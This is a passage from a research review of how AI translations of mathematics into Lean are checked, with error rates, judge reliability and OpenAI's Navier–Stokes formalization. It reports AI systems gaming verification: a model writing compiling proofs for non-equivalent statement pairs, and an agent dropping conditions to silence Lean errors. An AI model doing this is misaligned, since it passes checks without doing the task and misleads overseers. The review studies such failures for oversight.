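Restricting the tactics was not enough. In one pair that Li and colleagues examined, the reference is the theorem that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space (a space with a notion of distance) lie inside disjoint open sets. The translation is only the claim that two closed sets are disjoint if their intersection is empty, which is true by definition. BEq+ accepted the pair. When deriving the translation from the reference, its proof used the reference theorem even though it had already established the conclusion. When deriving the reference from the translation, it used Mathlib's own proof of the reference instead of the translation.

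SemantEq, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, starts from the steps that should be allowed, whatever program finds them. One statement has to turn into the other through a chain of such steps, and a second chain has to lead back. There are four kinds:

- rearranging the logic, such as changing the order of two conditions
- rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library
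- changing a variable, for example by replacing a general x with a particular expression
- weakening the statement, for example by dropping part of the conclusion

Weakening a statement is harmless because the chain of steps back to the original statement must recover whatever was removed. In the group example, each direction needs only a library theorem about even numbers. No step may prove the theorem's mathematical content. A program then inspects the fully spelled-out proof, which the kernel checks, to determine whether it actually relies on the assumed statement.

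SemantEq's search had 100% precision and 65.6% recall on 1,303 test pairs from ProofNetVerif, compared with 95.8% and 61.8% for BEq+. Li and colleagues had first changed 102 labels from equivalent to not equivalent, mostly after their own programs failed to confirm the pairs. These changes somewhat favour their method, but a person made each decision, and the ranking is the same with the original labels, where recall was 51.4% for SemantEq and 48.8% for BEq+. On 100 pairs chosen to fool such tests, SemantEq accepted none and BEq+ accepted 54. Those pairs include all ten of BEq+'s known false acceptances, so 54% does not estimate how often it errs in practice.

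Giving the search almost nine times as much computing time added at most three pairs, since many of the remaining ones need a step that the search can't take. A language model can take such steps, but it can also write proofs that compile without showing that the two statements are equivalent. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to prove both directions for 407 equivalent and 104 non-equivalent pairs. When the prompt required only a proof that compiles, the model succeeded in both directions for up to 45 of the non-equivalent pairs, all of which the audit rejected. When the prompt asked for honest rewording, the audit accepted 81.1% of the equivalent pairs and still none of the non-equivalent ones. Provers are improving fast, and if a separate program decides which proofs count, a better prover can find more of the true equivalences without letting in more false ones.

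All these tests compare a translation with a reference, so they are only as reliable as that reference. Poiroux and colleagues found faults in 118 of the 371 Lean references in ProofNet (31.8%), and a translation that repeats such a fault will pass. A new theorem from a language model usually has no reference, and having a person write one first would defeat much of the purpose of automatic translation. Equivalence tests are therefore most useful for benchmarks and training, where one trusted statement can be used to grade thousands of attempts.

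### Testing a statement by its consequences

Programmers check code by running it on cases where they know the right answer. One can test a translation similarly by listing facts that should follow from the theorem and facts that shouldn't. If the translation implies any that shouldn't, it has a fault.

Han and colleagues call such facts shadows. If a theorem says that A implies both B and C, its shadows might be "A implies B" and "A implies C". A translation passes if it implies every shadow and the shadows together imply it. A translation that left out C would fail the first requirement, and one that added another conclusion would fail the second. A language model drafts the shadows and the proofs that connect them, Lean confirms that the shadows together are equivalent to a reference, and mathematicians review them. This takes about ten minutes per theorem. The connecting proofs are written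 in advance and are mostly very short, which makes it hard to prove a conclusion without using the translation.

The following table compares five tests with expert judgement. The ShadowBench figures are for the 242 agent translations that compiled, and the ProofNet figures are for the output of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | ShadowBench precision | ShadowBench recall | ProofNet precision | ProofNet recall |
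|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 17.8% | 100% | 80.0% | 100% |
| Text overlap (BLEU) | 23.4% | 67.4% | 80.0% | 100% |
| Panel of LLM judges | 23.5% | 9.3% | 86.5% | 88.9% |
| BEq+ | 40.0% | 18.6% | 88.7% | 65.3% |
| Shadows | 100% | 93.0% | 100% | 100% |

On ShadowBench, BEq+ agreed with the experts in 80.6% of cases, less than the 82.2% that a test rejecting every translation would have achieved. It did so poorly because it checks only the final theorem, not the definitions the translation introduces. The shadow test agreed with the experts in 98.8% of cases, and its only mistakes were rejecting three correct translations whose supporting definitions had unexpected names.

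The shadows also help show whether a wrong translation is too weak or too strong. The strongest system, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and the Numina-Lean-Agent tools, produced 110 compiling translations with proofs. Of these, 20 passed completely, and another 20 followed from the shadows but did not imply all of them, so they were probably too weak. Only 5 implied every shadow without following from them, which suggests they were too strong. One would expect this imbalance if requiring a proof removes false statements but leaves weak ones. Lean could confirm neither direction for the other 65.

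Shadows still depend on a formal reference, and Han and colleagues withdrew one problem after finding an error in their reference. In 2026, Mohammad and Sheikh introduced Bidirectional Provability Fingerprinting, which does not need a reference.

1. A language model reads the English theorem and proposes probes. It predicts which of them should follow from the theorem, which should imply it, and which should do neither.
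2. A model translates the probes into Lean, and the system discards any that don't compile.
3. Lean's automatic tactics get 30 seconds to settle each implication between the translation and a probe.
4. The score is 1 minus the weighted share of probes with an unexpected result. Translations that score at least 0.93 pass, those below 0.78 fail, and a person looks at the rest.

One of their probes exposed the translation of the uniform continuity theorem that omitted the word "closed". The probe applies the theorem to 1/x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. The correct theorem does not cover this case, but the faulty translation gives the unexpected result that 1/x is uniformly continuous there.

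To find good probes, the system makes altered copies of the theorem, for instance by dropping an assumption or swapping two quantifiers. A language model then looks for facts that would distinguish the original from each copy.

Mohammad and Sheikh tested the method on DriftBench, which they say has 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements, although their breakdown by type adds up to 2,132. At a false-alarm rate of 3.0%, the method detected 89.6% of the altered statements. At the same false-alarm rate, an LLM judge running on an unnamed frontier model detected 63.3%, and back-translation detected 58.9%. The new method found over 90% of the quantifier errors and missing assumptions but only 66% of the errors in converting between types.

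### Do these results carry over to natural errors?

The wrong statements in the main part of DriftBench came from fixed rules, so nobody can dispute the labels. But the system uses the same four kinds of alteration to search for probes, so it was tested on the kinds of mistakes it looks for. This explains only part of its lead, since it still detected 83.2% with generic probes. In a pilot study of 400 translations by a model, the four kinds also covered 94% of the errors that people found, so the rules seem fairly realistic.

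Better evidence comes from a separate set of 384 translations produced by a language model. Two experts labelled them independently, with a kappa of 0.81. Agreement with the experts was 0.77 for the method and 0.58 for the LLM judge. The method's advantage over the judge therefore seems to carry over to natural errors, though the 89.6% detection rate may not, because Mohammad and Sheikh don't give a detection rate for this set.

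Mohammad and Sheikh call a translation faithful if it can be proved equivalent in Mathlib to a version a competent mathematician would accept. By that definition, the extreme value theorem with its quantifiers swapped is a faithful translation of the real one, because both are provable and therefore provably equivalent. A perfect prover would show that every true theorem implies the same probes and follows from all of them. The method can tell two true theorems apart only because its prover stops after 30 seconds. Mohammad and Sheikh trace 63% of the method's false alarms to unfinished proof searches and suggest using stronger provers, which would reduce those false alarms. But stronger provers could also make it harder to notice a true statement that is too weak, unless something like SemantEq's audit controls which proofs count.

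Probes also miss errors that nobody thinks to test for. The false translation about monoids passed every probe tried, but a probe using the homomorphism that maps 1 and 2 to the same element would have exposed the error.

### What a reader still has to decide

A proof can only relate formal statements to each other, so in each of these tests a person or model must first read the English and decide what it means. With BEq and SemantEq, whoever writes the reference makes that decision. With shadows, mathematicians make it when they review the reference and the facts to be tested. In fingerprinting, a language model decides by predicting what the theorem should imply. If it misunderstands the theorem in the same way as the translator, the incorrect translation will pass the probes.

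Ordinary language is ambiguous, as Mensfelt and colleagues stress, so there is sometimes no single correct translation to test against. Lean can prove that the general extreme value theorem implies the version for sets of real numbers, but no proof can show which version an author meant.

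## How often are translated statements wrong?

The most careful measurement so far is in *Beyond Compilation*, which Zhang and colleagues revised in October 2026 (the first version has different numbers). They took 227 statements from four university textbooks: 97 in algebra, 63 in topology, 48 in real analysis and 19 in complex analysis. The books contain no Lean code, so they had no correct formal versions to compare the translations with. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two LLM judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each scored it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

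To compare this rule with human judgment, they ran Aristotle, a Lean system from the company Harmonic, on 60 randomly chosen statements. One output was missing, and three reviewers graded the other 59 blind. The rule agreed with the majority of the reviewers on 54 (91.5%), while LeanScorer, the checklist method, agreed on only 45. There isn't much room for a higher score, because the reviewers agreed with each other only 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the pair.

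The rule is more reliable when it accepts a translation than when it rejects one. The reviewers confirmed that 44 of the 46 translations it accepted were faithful, but they thought 3 of the 7 compiling translations it rejected were faithful too.

### A GPT-5.2 agent and its rejected translations

Zhang and colleagues then applied the rule to translations by an agent running GPT-5.2. The agent could ask the Herald project's specialized translator for a draft, look up names in Mathlib, search the web and run Lean. Of its 227 translations, 198 compiled (87.2%) and 131 passed the rule (57.7%). Three reviewers read the 67 translations that compiled but did not pass (29.5%). By majority, they judged 54 of these wrong (23.8% of all 227) and 13 faithful.

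Some errors also get past the rule. An expert who checked 70 of the accepted translations found 3 unfaithful. At that rate, about 6 of the 131 accepted translations would be wrong, bringing the total to about 60 wrong translations among the 198 that compiled, or 30%.

Seven other systems wrote each translation in a single reply, without tools. The judge rejected 145 of these translations. Nobody had graded the rejected ones, so Zhang and colleagues had two newer models review them. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean and the textbooks, classified each rejection as a translation error, a mistake by the judge or a defect in the textbook's statement. GPT-6.1 Sol then checked the classifications. The review classified 132 of the 145 rejections as translation errors. On 69 other rejected translations that people had already graded, it missed 10 of the 57 errors.

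The following table covers four of these systems, the agent, and two models released after the judges.

| System | Compiles | Accepted | Rejected translations that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald's translator | 21.6% | 10.1% | 23 of 26 |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3% | 13.8% | 11 of 14 |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6% | 12.4% | 44 of 46 |
| GPT-5.2, single reply | 23.8% | 19.8% | 7 of 9 |
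| GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2% | 57.7% | 54 of 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, single reply | 94.3% | 83.3% | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, single reply | 96.0% | 83.3% | 3 of 29 |

People decided which of the agent's rejected translations were wrong, and the two reviewing models decided for the other systems.

### What Lean's error messages add

Zhang and colleagues also tested which of the agent's tools produce the gap. They ran the agent on every statement with all eight combinations of drafting, search and feedback from Lean. On average, feedback raised the share of statements that compiled by 49.3 percentage points but the share that passed the rule by only 27.2. The other 22.1 points are statements that compile only because of the feedback but that the judges still reject.

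With no tools, 54 translations compiled and 45 of them passed. With feedback alone, 203 compiled and 127 passed. Feedback gave 90 statements an acceptable translation they had lacked, and only 8 lost one. It mainly turned translations that didn't compile into either good translations or ones with errors that Lean can't detect.

The agent's design makes this likely. Its instructions include checking the meaning before it finishes, but a run ends as soon as Lean reports a pass, so the agent can remove an error message by dropping the condition that caused it.

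Search raised the compilation rate by 9.7 points and the acceptance rate by 8.5, so most of the additional translations that compiled were also accepted. When the agent had feedback but no drafts, adding search cut the number of rejected translations from 76 to 57, probably because the agent could look up the right definition instead of trying alternatives until one compiled. Drafts from Herald's translator made almost no difference to acceptance.

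Among agents with feedback, 82.9% of runs with one or two steps ended in an acceptable translation, compared with 11.5% of runs with 19 to 24 steps. Length may not cause the failures, since harder statements take more steps and a run that never compiles continues to the limit of 24. But a long run is still a warning sign, so a reviewer with little time could start with the translations that took the most steps.

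A larger test with an older model shows the same pattern. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAN-GAP*, had several systems translate all 1,966 exercises of a graduate algebra textbook. In a single reply, GPT-5 produced at least one compiling statement for 44.1% of the exercises. Codex, a coding agent that also ran GPT-5 but retried with Lean's error messages, did so for 95.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged every file, whether or not it compiled, and rated 45.1% of GPT-5's files and 51.2% of Codex's as faithful. Codex's compilation rate was therefore more than double GPT-5's, but its faithfulness rate was only six points higher. Codex also had a larger share of vacuous statements, 4.6% compared with 2.2%. Lee and colleagues did not calibrate the judge against experts, so the comparison between the two systems is more trustworthy than either percentage.

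### Newer translators and an older judge

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra translated the same 227 textbook statements in a single reply, without tools. Both models' translations compiled more often than those of the GPT-5.2 agent with all its tools. GPT-5.2 was the only judge because Gemini 2.5 Pro was not available for these runs. GPT-5.2 accepted 83.3% of each model's translations, compared with 20.7% of its own single-reply translations.

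The judge rejected 25 of Astra's compiling translations and 29 of Opus's, or about 12%, but the two-model review classified only 4 of these 54 rejections as translation errors. It attributed 32 to mistakes by the judge, 11 to defective textbook statements and 7 to one or the other.

One of the defective statements is the textbook's claim about two continuous functions that agree on a dense subset, which assumes that the domain is Hausdorff instead of the codomain. Both models translated it literally and produced essentially the same Lean code, but GPT-5.2 gave Opus's version 10 points and Astra's 4, objecting that the codomain had to be Hausdorff. The objection is mathematically correct, but the error is in the textbook. GPT-5.2 rejected another translation because it took a product of two swaps to be the inverse of the intended permutation, but a computation in Lean showed that the product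 was the intended permutation. The evidence that the judge is inconsistent doesn't depend on the reviewing models, because Lean proved nine pairs of statements equivalent that GPT-5.2 had graded differently.

Zhang and colleagues count 18 defective statements among the 227, half of them false as printed. Opus added the missing assumption to three of the false ones, while Astra translated those three literally. GPT-5.2 rejected Opus's repairs and gave Astra's versions 10 points, but on a fourth false statement it did the opposite. It isn't obvious whether repair or literal translation is better, because a repair produces a true theorem but can hide the source's error from an overseer.

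Opus made the clearest of the four translation errors. Its statement was supposed to count the different groups with n elements, but Lean filled in a missing detail in a way that made the code compare every group using the same built-in multiplication. The count was therefore, in effect, always 1, even though there are two groups with four elements.

These results don't establish how often the two models are wrong. Nobody reviewed the 189 translations that the judge accepted from each. If 3 in 70 of them were wrong, as with the older agent, each model would have about 8 further errors, and 4% to 5% of its compiling translations would be wrong. The review could also have missed errors among the rejected translations, and in its first stage Claude Opus 5.5 assessed its own work. The textbooks are public, so both models may have seen the statements in training.

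### When most rejections are false alarms

Simple arithmetic explains why a judge's rejections can mean so little for a good translator. Suppose that a share e of a system's compiling translations is wrong. Let m be the share of wrong translations that the judge misses, and f the share of faithful ones that it rejects. As a share of all compiling translations, the judge then correctly rejects e(1 − m) and wrongly rejects (1 − e)f. The share of its rejections that are real errors is therefore

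e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

If f and m are both 10% and 300 of 1,000 compiling translations are wrong, the judge rejects 270 of the wrong translations and 70 of the 700 faithful ones, so 79% of its rejections are real errors. If only 10 of the 1,000 are wrong, the judge rejects 9 of them and 99 of the 990 faithful ones, so only 8% of its rejections are real errors, even though f and m haven't changed. Similarly, when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease, most positive results can be false.

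In general, most rejections are wrong when e is below f/(1 − m + f), which is 10% in this example. The GPT-5.2 agent's e was well above 10%, and the newer models' seems to be well below it. The judge did not improve. Zhang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.2, as the judge, wrongly rejected about 8% of the agent's faithful translations and at least 11% to 12% of the newer models'.

The judge's false rejections therefore limit how low a measured error rate can go. If f, the share of correct translations that the judge rejects, is 10%, it would reject a tenth of a perfect translator's work. Near this limit, small changes in f affect the measured rate more than translation errors do. GPT-5.2 accepted 88.3% of Astra's compiling translations. If m, the share of wrong translations that the judge accepts, is 10%, then 4.5% of Astra's compiling translations are wrong when f is 8%, and none are wrong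 when f is 11.7%.

The judge can still rank systems correctly if f and m are the same for all of them, because the share of statements it accepts then rises with the share that are faithful. However, false alarms most often occurred because GPT-5.2 didn't recognize an unusual but equivalent way of writing the statement. A system with an unusual style could therefore rank below a less accurate one.

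The judge's acceptances become more reliable as translators improve. In the example with 30% errors, the judge accepts 30 wrong translations and 630 faithful ones, so 4.5% of the accepted statements are wrong. This is close to the 4.3% that the expert found for the GPT-5.2 agent. With 1% errors, the judge accepts 1 wrong translation and 891 faithful ones, so about 0.1% are wrong. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, but even if the judge missed all ten wrong translations, only 1.1% of the accepted statements would be wrong.

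People who rely on the accepted statements thus benefit from better translators even if the judge stays the same. The drawback is false alarms, since someone has to look through 108 rejections to find 9 errors. Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Fyan*, a system for formalizing whole documents, consider the false alarms acceptable because, in a project of that size, an error that slips through becomes part of every later proof that uses the statement. Their argument is persuasive when a model does the retranslating, but less so when a scarce expert has to do it or when a translator under pressure to change a correct statement might make it worse.

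Asking the same judge again doesn't help much. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade each rejected translation five more times, and 37 of the 50 false alarms remained. Giving it the relevant definitions from Mathlib made almost no difference. Counting only the translations that a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also rejected worked somewhat better. This removed 20 false alarms and kept all 4 real errors, which raised the share of real errors among the rejections from 7% to 12%. A newer judge would probably help more.

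### Benchmarks, textbooks and OpenAI's release

*FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), an older project, started with much worse translations. It built a benchmark by translating problems ranging from school olympiads to undergraduate courses. After the check with Lean, 92.4% of the material remained. Several language models then checked each statement by back-translation and unanimously approved only 32.7%. A prover removed a few more statements by proving their negations. Finally, twelve experts at the level of olympiad medallists read the remaining statements, at a cost of $6.89 per statement, and rejected 28% of them.

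The experts' 28% rejection rate is much higher than the roughly 4% error rate among translations that passed Zhang and colleagues' rule, even though FormalMATH used more filters. Weaker judges may explain part of the difference, but the quality of the candidates probably matters as much. If three quarters of the candidates are wrong, a judge with f and m at 10% accepts 75 wrong translations and 225 faithful ones out of every 1,000 candidates, so a quarter of the translations it accepts are wrong. The FormalMATH translators and judges are now long out of date, so the 28% is weak evidence about current systems.

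Agents have since translated whole textbooks, mostly with complete proofs. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a DeepSeek model to compare the Lean statements from three such projects with their sources. The model flagged 42% of statements as divergent in the team's own numerical analysis project, 25% in M2F, which covers analysis, and 18% in RepoProver, which covers algebraic combinatorics. The team suspects that Mathlib's better coverage of combinatorics explains part of the difference.

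In many of the divergent cases, the Lean code covers only part of a definition or theorem, or adds an assumption that the textbook doesn't make. In one case, the textbook has a theorem about n × n matrices of any size, but the Lean code has seven separate theorems for n = 1 to 7. These changes all make a theorem easier to prove, so requiring a proof doesn't rule them out.

Two of the researchers regraded 20 statements from their own project. They agreed with all 10 of the judge's acceptances and with 8 of its 10 rejections. In one of the two wrong rejections, the textbook calls a matrix stable if some constant bounds all its powers. The Lean definition takes the constant as an input, which is common in Mathlib, but the judge rejected this as an added assumption. If 8 in 10 of all rejections are right, the 42% would fall to about 34%, though 10 cases are too few to be sure. The M2F figure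 has a different weakness. For all but 30 of its 1,864 statements, the judge compared the Lean code with descriptions that M2F had written, so it could not detect a misreading of the book that affected both.

People make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean statements by hand for the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal. After mathematicians had reviewed all 50, audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found mistakes in 11 (22%), which the team then fixed. For 7 other papers, the audits showed that the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One theorem, for example, bounds a positive quantity by an expression containing log ℓ, which is 0 when ℓ = 1. Newer models with time to test special cases in Lean can evidently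 catch errors that experts miss.

A reliable translator should also give equivalent results for two wordings of the same theorem. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) reports that only 19% to 56% of such pairs of translations were equivalent, depending on the model. Few of the differences were changes of meaning, because in most of the inconsistent pairs at least one translation had failed to compile. The study also tested equivalence with BEq+, which often fails to recognize equivalent statements, so the true rates may be higher.

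Moore and Shah (2026) found in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* that rewording a statement can even help. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reworded ProofNet's English statements, its own compile rate rose from 37.5% to 47.2%, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 9.7% to 7.0%. Claude wrote the new wording from the formal code, which may have brought the English closer to Lean. Both models are old, and Moore and Shah measured compilation and text overlap but not faithfulness. Wording clearly affects whether a translation compiles, but there is much less evidence that it changes the meaning of translations that do compile.

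Four days after OpenAI's October 2026 release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. In November, Kevin Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code on Xena and found a more basic problem in about 38 cases (13%), where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Sometimes it covers only intermediate results, as with the paper on Lech's conjecture. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published while some of the formalizations were incomplete.

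The 13% are cases with no translation of the main theorem, so the figure is not a rate of translation errors. In the other 252 or so, the headline statement, meaning the formal statement of the main result, is at least an attempt to express what the paper claims. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically checked whether these statements do so correctly.

### Why the rates don't belong on one line

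These figures don't establish a trend, even though they go from 28% wrong in 2025 to about 1% in late 2026. The following table shows why. It includes ShadowBench, the collection of graduate and research-level theorems on which agents did badly.

| Material | Translator | Not faithful | Out of | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad to undergraduate problems (FormalMATH) | specialized models, by 2025 | 28% | statements that passed every automatic filter | 12 experts |
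| Graduate algebra exercises (LEAN-GAP) | Codex with GPT-5 | 49% | all files, compiling or not | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| University textbooks | GPT-5.2 agent | about 30% | compiling statements | people, partly by extrapolation |
| University textbooks | GPT-6 Astra | at least 0.5% | compiling statements | two models, which saw only the rejected ones |
| Numerical analysis textbook | agents with Claude Opus 4.6 | 42% | formalized statements | a DeepSeek model |
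| Graduate and research theorems (ShadowBench) | six agent set-ups | 82% | compiling statements | two experts |
| Main theorems of *Annals* papers | mathematicians | 22% | statements that experts had reviewed | models, then people |

An error rate can depend heavily on the denominator. The 54 errors that people confirmed in the GPT-5.2 agent's work are 24% of all its translations, 27% of those that compiled and 81% of those that the judges rejected. A low error rate also doesn't always mean that a system translates well. GPT-5.2 without tools had only 7 known errors in 227 statements, mainly because three quarters of its translations didn't compile.

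Difficulty matters at least as much. Zhang and colleagues told their systems not to invent definitions, and most of the textbook statements didn't need any. The ShadowBench translations include several new definitions, each of which can be wrong. So the newest models' low error rate on textbook statements is weak evidence about research papers, where a new result may involve concepts that Mathlib lacks. Han and colleagues also tested earlier models, so it isn't clear how much of the 82% would remain today.

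Finally, people disagree about what counts as the same claim. Zhao and colleagues took 300 translations that experts had labelled, half as consistent with their source and half as inconsistent, and rechecked them all against a single criterion. They changed 56 labels from consistent to inconsistent and none in the other direction, which raised the share of inconsistent translations from 50% to 69%. An LLM judge had caught 82% of the inconsistent translations by the original labels, but only 64% by the new ones.

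## Does a verified formal proof show that the informal argument was sound?

If the headline statement of some Lean code faithfully translates a paper's main theorem, and the kernel has accepted a proof of it, then the theorem is true. The paper's written argument for the theorem may still be unsound, meaning that some step doesn't follow from earlier steps and known facts. An unsound argument can reach a true conclusion. For example, "canceling" the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid step.

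### A wrong factorization and a correct Lean proof

Bastounis and colleagues tested this with a short theorem: the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra Ultra, the following proof. The roots of p are −1, which counts twice, and 1, which counts once. Hence

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0,

because both factors are nonnegative when x ≥ −1.

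This proof contains two mistakes. First, the product (x − 1)(x + 1)² expands to x³ + x² − x − 1, which differs from p(x) because it equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) = 1. Second, x − 1 is negative for every x below 1, so the inequality would not follow even if the factorization were right. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and neither is x + 1 when x ≥ −1, so the theorem is true.

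The user asked ChatGPT to write this argument as a Lean proof and to provide code that compiles. ChatGPT worked out the correct roots and returned a valid proof, which one could write like this:

```lean
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) ^ 2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
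```

The tactic `ring` proves an equation by expanding both sides. A translation of the user's argument would have `(x - 1) * (x + 1) ^ 2` in the `have` line, and `ring` would fail because that equation is false. No answer could satisfy both of the user's requests, and ChatGPT's answer satisfied the second. Someone who knows only that the code compiles can conclude that the theorem is true, but can't tell whether the written factorization is correct.

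In another of their examples, the written proof is correct. If A is a real symmetric matrix, so that aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ, then the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is at least 0. The written proof first changes the basis to make A diagonal, after which the sum is a sum of squared eigenvalues. ChatGPT's Lean proof keeps the original matrix and uses the symmetry directly:

tr(A²) = Σ aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ² ≥ 0.

This proof is simpler, but it doesn't check the change of basis. If the user had made a mistake in that step, the Lean code would still have compiled.

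### Revising until Lean accepts

Bastounis and colleagues trace both results to the procedure that many systems follow:

1. The system receives a faithful formal statement and a written proof.
2. It writes a formal proof, using the written one as a guide.
3. It runs Lean. If Lean accepts the formal proof, the system stops. Otherwise it revises the proof and tries again.

Lean never compares the formal proof with the written one. If the written proof contains a false step, a faithful translation contains a false claim, and Lean will not accept a proof of that claim. The system can then produce an accepted proof only by departing from the written one. A model rewarded in training when Lean accepts its proofs will therefore learn to repair or replace bad arguments.

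A finished formal proof can still be evidence that the written proof is sound, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much the translator relied on the text. Suppose that 200 of a model's 1,000 written proofs of true theorems contain a false step. A weak translator that relies heavily on the text might produce formal proofs for 60% of the sound proofs and 5% of the flawed ones, or 480 and 10. Only about 2% of the written proofs it succeeded on would be flawed. A strong translator that can find its own proofs might succeed on 95% of the sound proofs and 90% of the flawed ones, or 760 and 180. About 19% of those would be flawed, close to the 20% in the original set.

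Current systems seem closer to the strong translator. On AutoformBench, Claude Opus 5 did almost as well without the textbook's proof as with it. As provers improve, Lean's acceptance becomes weaker evidence that the written argument was sound, even though it settles the truth of more theorems. Acceptance still rules out arguments for false theorems, so it is more informative about a model whose mistakes usually lead to false conclusions.

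Published papers by models do contain such mistakes. Of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, three have been withdrawn because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code, according to Xena. If their theorems are true anyway, a strong system could probably have formalized them and left the wrong sign in the papers.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

The most prominent case is OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. According to OpenAI, its agents found the solution on September 5, 2026, about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the one behind those agents, then spent 17 hours formalizing and verifying the proof in Lean. The written proof, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, is 166 pages long. Science blogger Francisco Villatoro counts more than 423,500 lines of Lean code in 817 files (*El problema del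 milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*, 2026).

Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the paper and the code differ. The first is an estimate for functions on a torus, which one can picture as a square with opposite edges joined. Let N be the operator that takes the derivative in the fixed direction (√2 − 1, 1), and let N⁻¹ be the operator that undoes it for functions with average 0. For a function G, write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The paper has

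‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄,

where the constant Cₘ does not depend on F. The closest Lean theorem needs ‖F‖ₘ₊₅ on the right, so it requires control of one more derivative of F.

The difference comes from how the two proofs bound a sum of waves. F is a sum of waves with whole-number frequencies k = (k₁, k₂). If the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are bounded, the wave with frequency k has size at most about |k|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. Taking m derivatives multiplies this by |k|ᵐ, and applying N⁻¹ can multiply it by about |k| once more. That leaves |k|⁻³, which is small enough for the sum over all k to be finite. The Lean proof uses a sum with exponent −4, so it needs one more derivative of F to be bounded.

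The paper's calculation looks right, so this mismatch doesn't reveal an error in it. The Lean proof also still holds, because F is smooth and so has the extra derivative, and the kernel has checked that the later formal steps work with the weaker estimate. But Lean has not verified the estimate printed in the paper.

The second difference concerns pressure. To show that no smooth solution lasts forever, OpenAI has to rule out a second solution that has the same force but never blows up. The paper takes two solutions and shows that the difference between their velocities, w, is 0. One step bounds the effect of the pressure difference, π, far from the centre. It uses a smooth function χ that is 1 inside a ball of radius R and falls to 0 outside. Let B measure the size of w in this region and A the size of its gradient. The paper's bound is

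|∫ π w · ∇χ| ≤ (C/R) · ((B + 1)√B + R^(−3/4) · B^(3/4)),

and the Lean bound is

|∫ π w · ∇χ| ≤ C · ((√B + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) · B^(3/4)).

The proofs differ too. Both use Riesz transforms, operators that help recover the pressure from the velocity. The paper cites a theorem that these operators are bounded on the space L^(3/2). The Lean proof uses the corresponding result for L², the space of square-integrable functions, where it is much easier to prove, and combines it with an inequality that bounds a function by its gradient. This is where A comes from. Avoiding a deep theorem was probably convenient in Lean, though OpenAI doesn't explain the choice.

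Neither bound follows directly from the other. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the paper's only at almost every moment. The two probably serve the purpose equally well, because a standard inequality bounds B by a constant times A + 1/R, and after that substitution both bounds grow like A^(3/2)/R when A is large.

Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They object to treating the code as a check of the paper. They also expect substantial mismatches in OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations, but they have examined it only briefly.

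Public reports differ in how they describe what was formalized. They quote the repository as offering formalizations of "the results", which is accurate, and Quanta Magazine likewise reported that the result had passed a check in Lean. But The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* described the code as a formalisation "of the argument", which could easily lead a reader to conclude that Lean had checked the paper line by line.

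OpenAI does not appear to have replied. Villatoro has replied, and goes further than Bastounis and colleagues. After reading the paper twice, Villatoro found its ideas convincing but its explanations incomplete in several places. Villatoro also argues that nobody can know whether the theorem is true until mathematicians have read the Lean code, because a conceptual error in any line could invalidate the proof. This overlooks Lean's kernel, which checks the proof, so people need to read only the final statement and its definitions. They would need to read the rest of the code if the aim were to understand the proof.

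To find the mismatches, Bastounis and colleagues told ChatGPT, again running GPT-6 Astra Ultra, that they suspected a particular estimate had been mistranslated, and asked it to point out discrepancies. Each response took a little over three minutes. The prompts were leading, and the researchers then had to do slow and delicate checks by hand. The result is still encouraging for oversight, because a model can evidently help people compare a proof with its translation, even when a model from the same family produced the translation.

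### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also claim, much more generally, that faithful translation is harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program.

They imagine a textbook that lists polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, all with whole-number coefficients. The author picks one of them, p, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation

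p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

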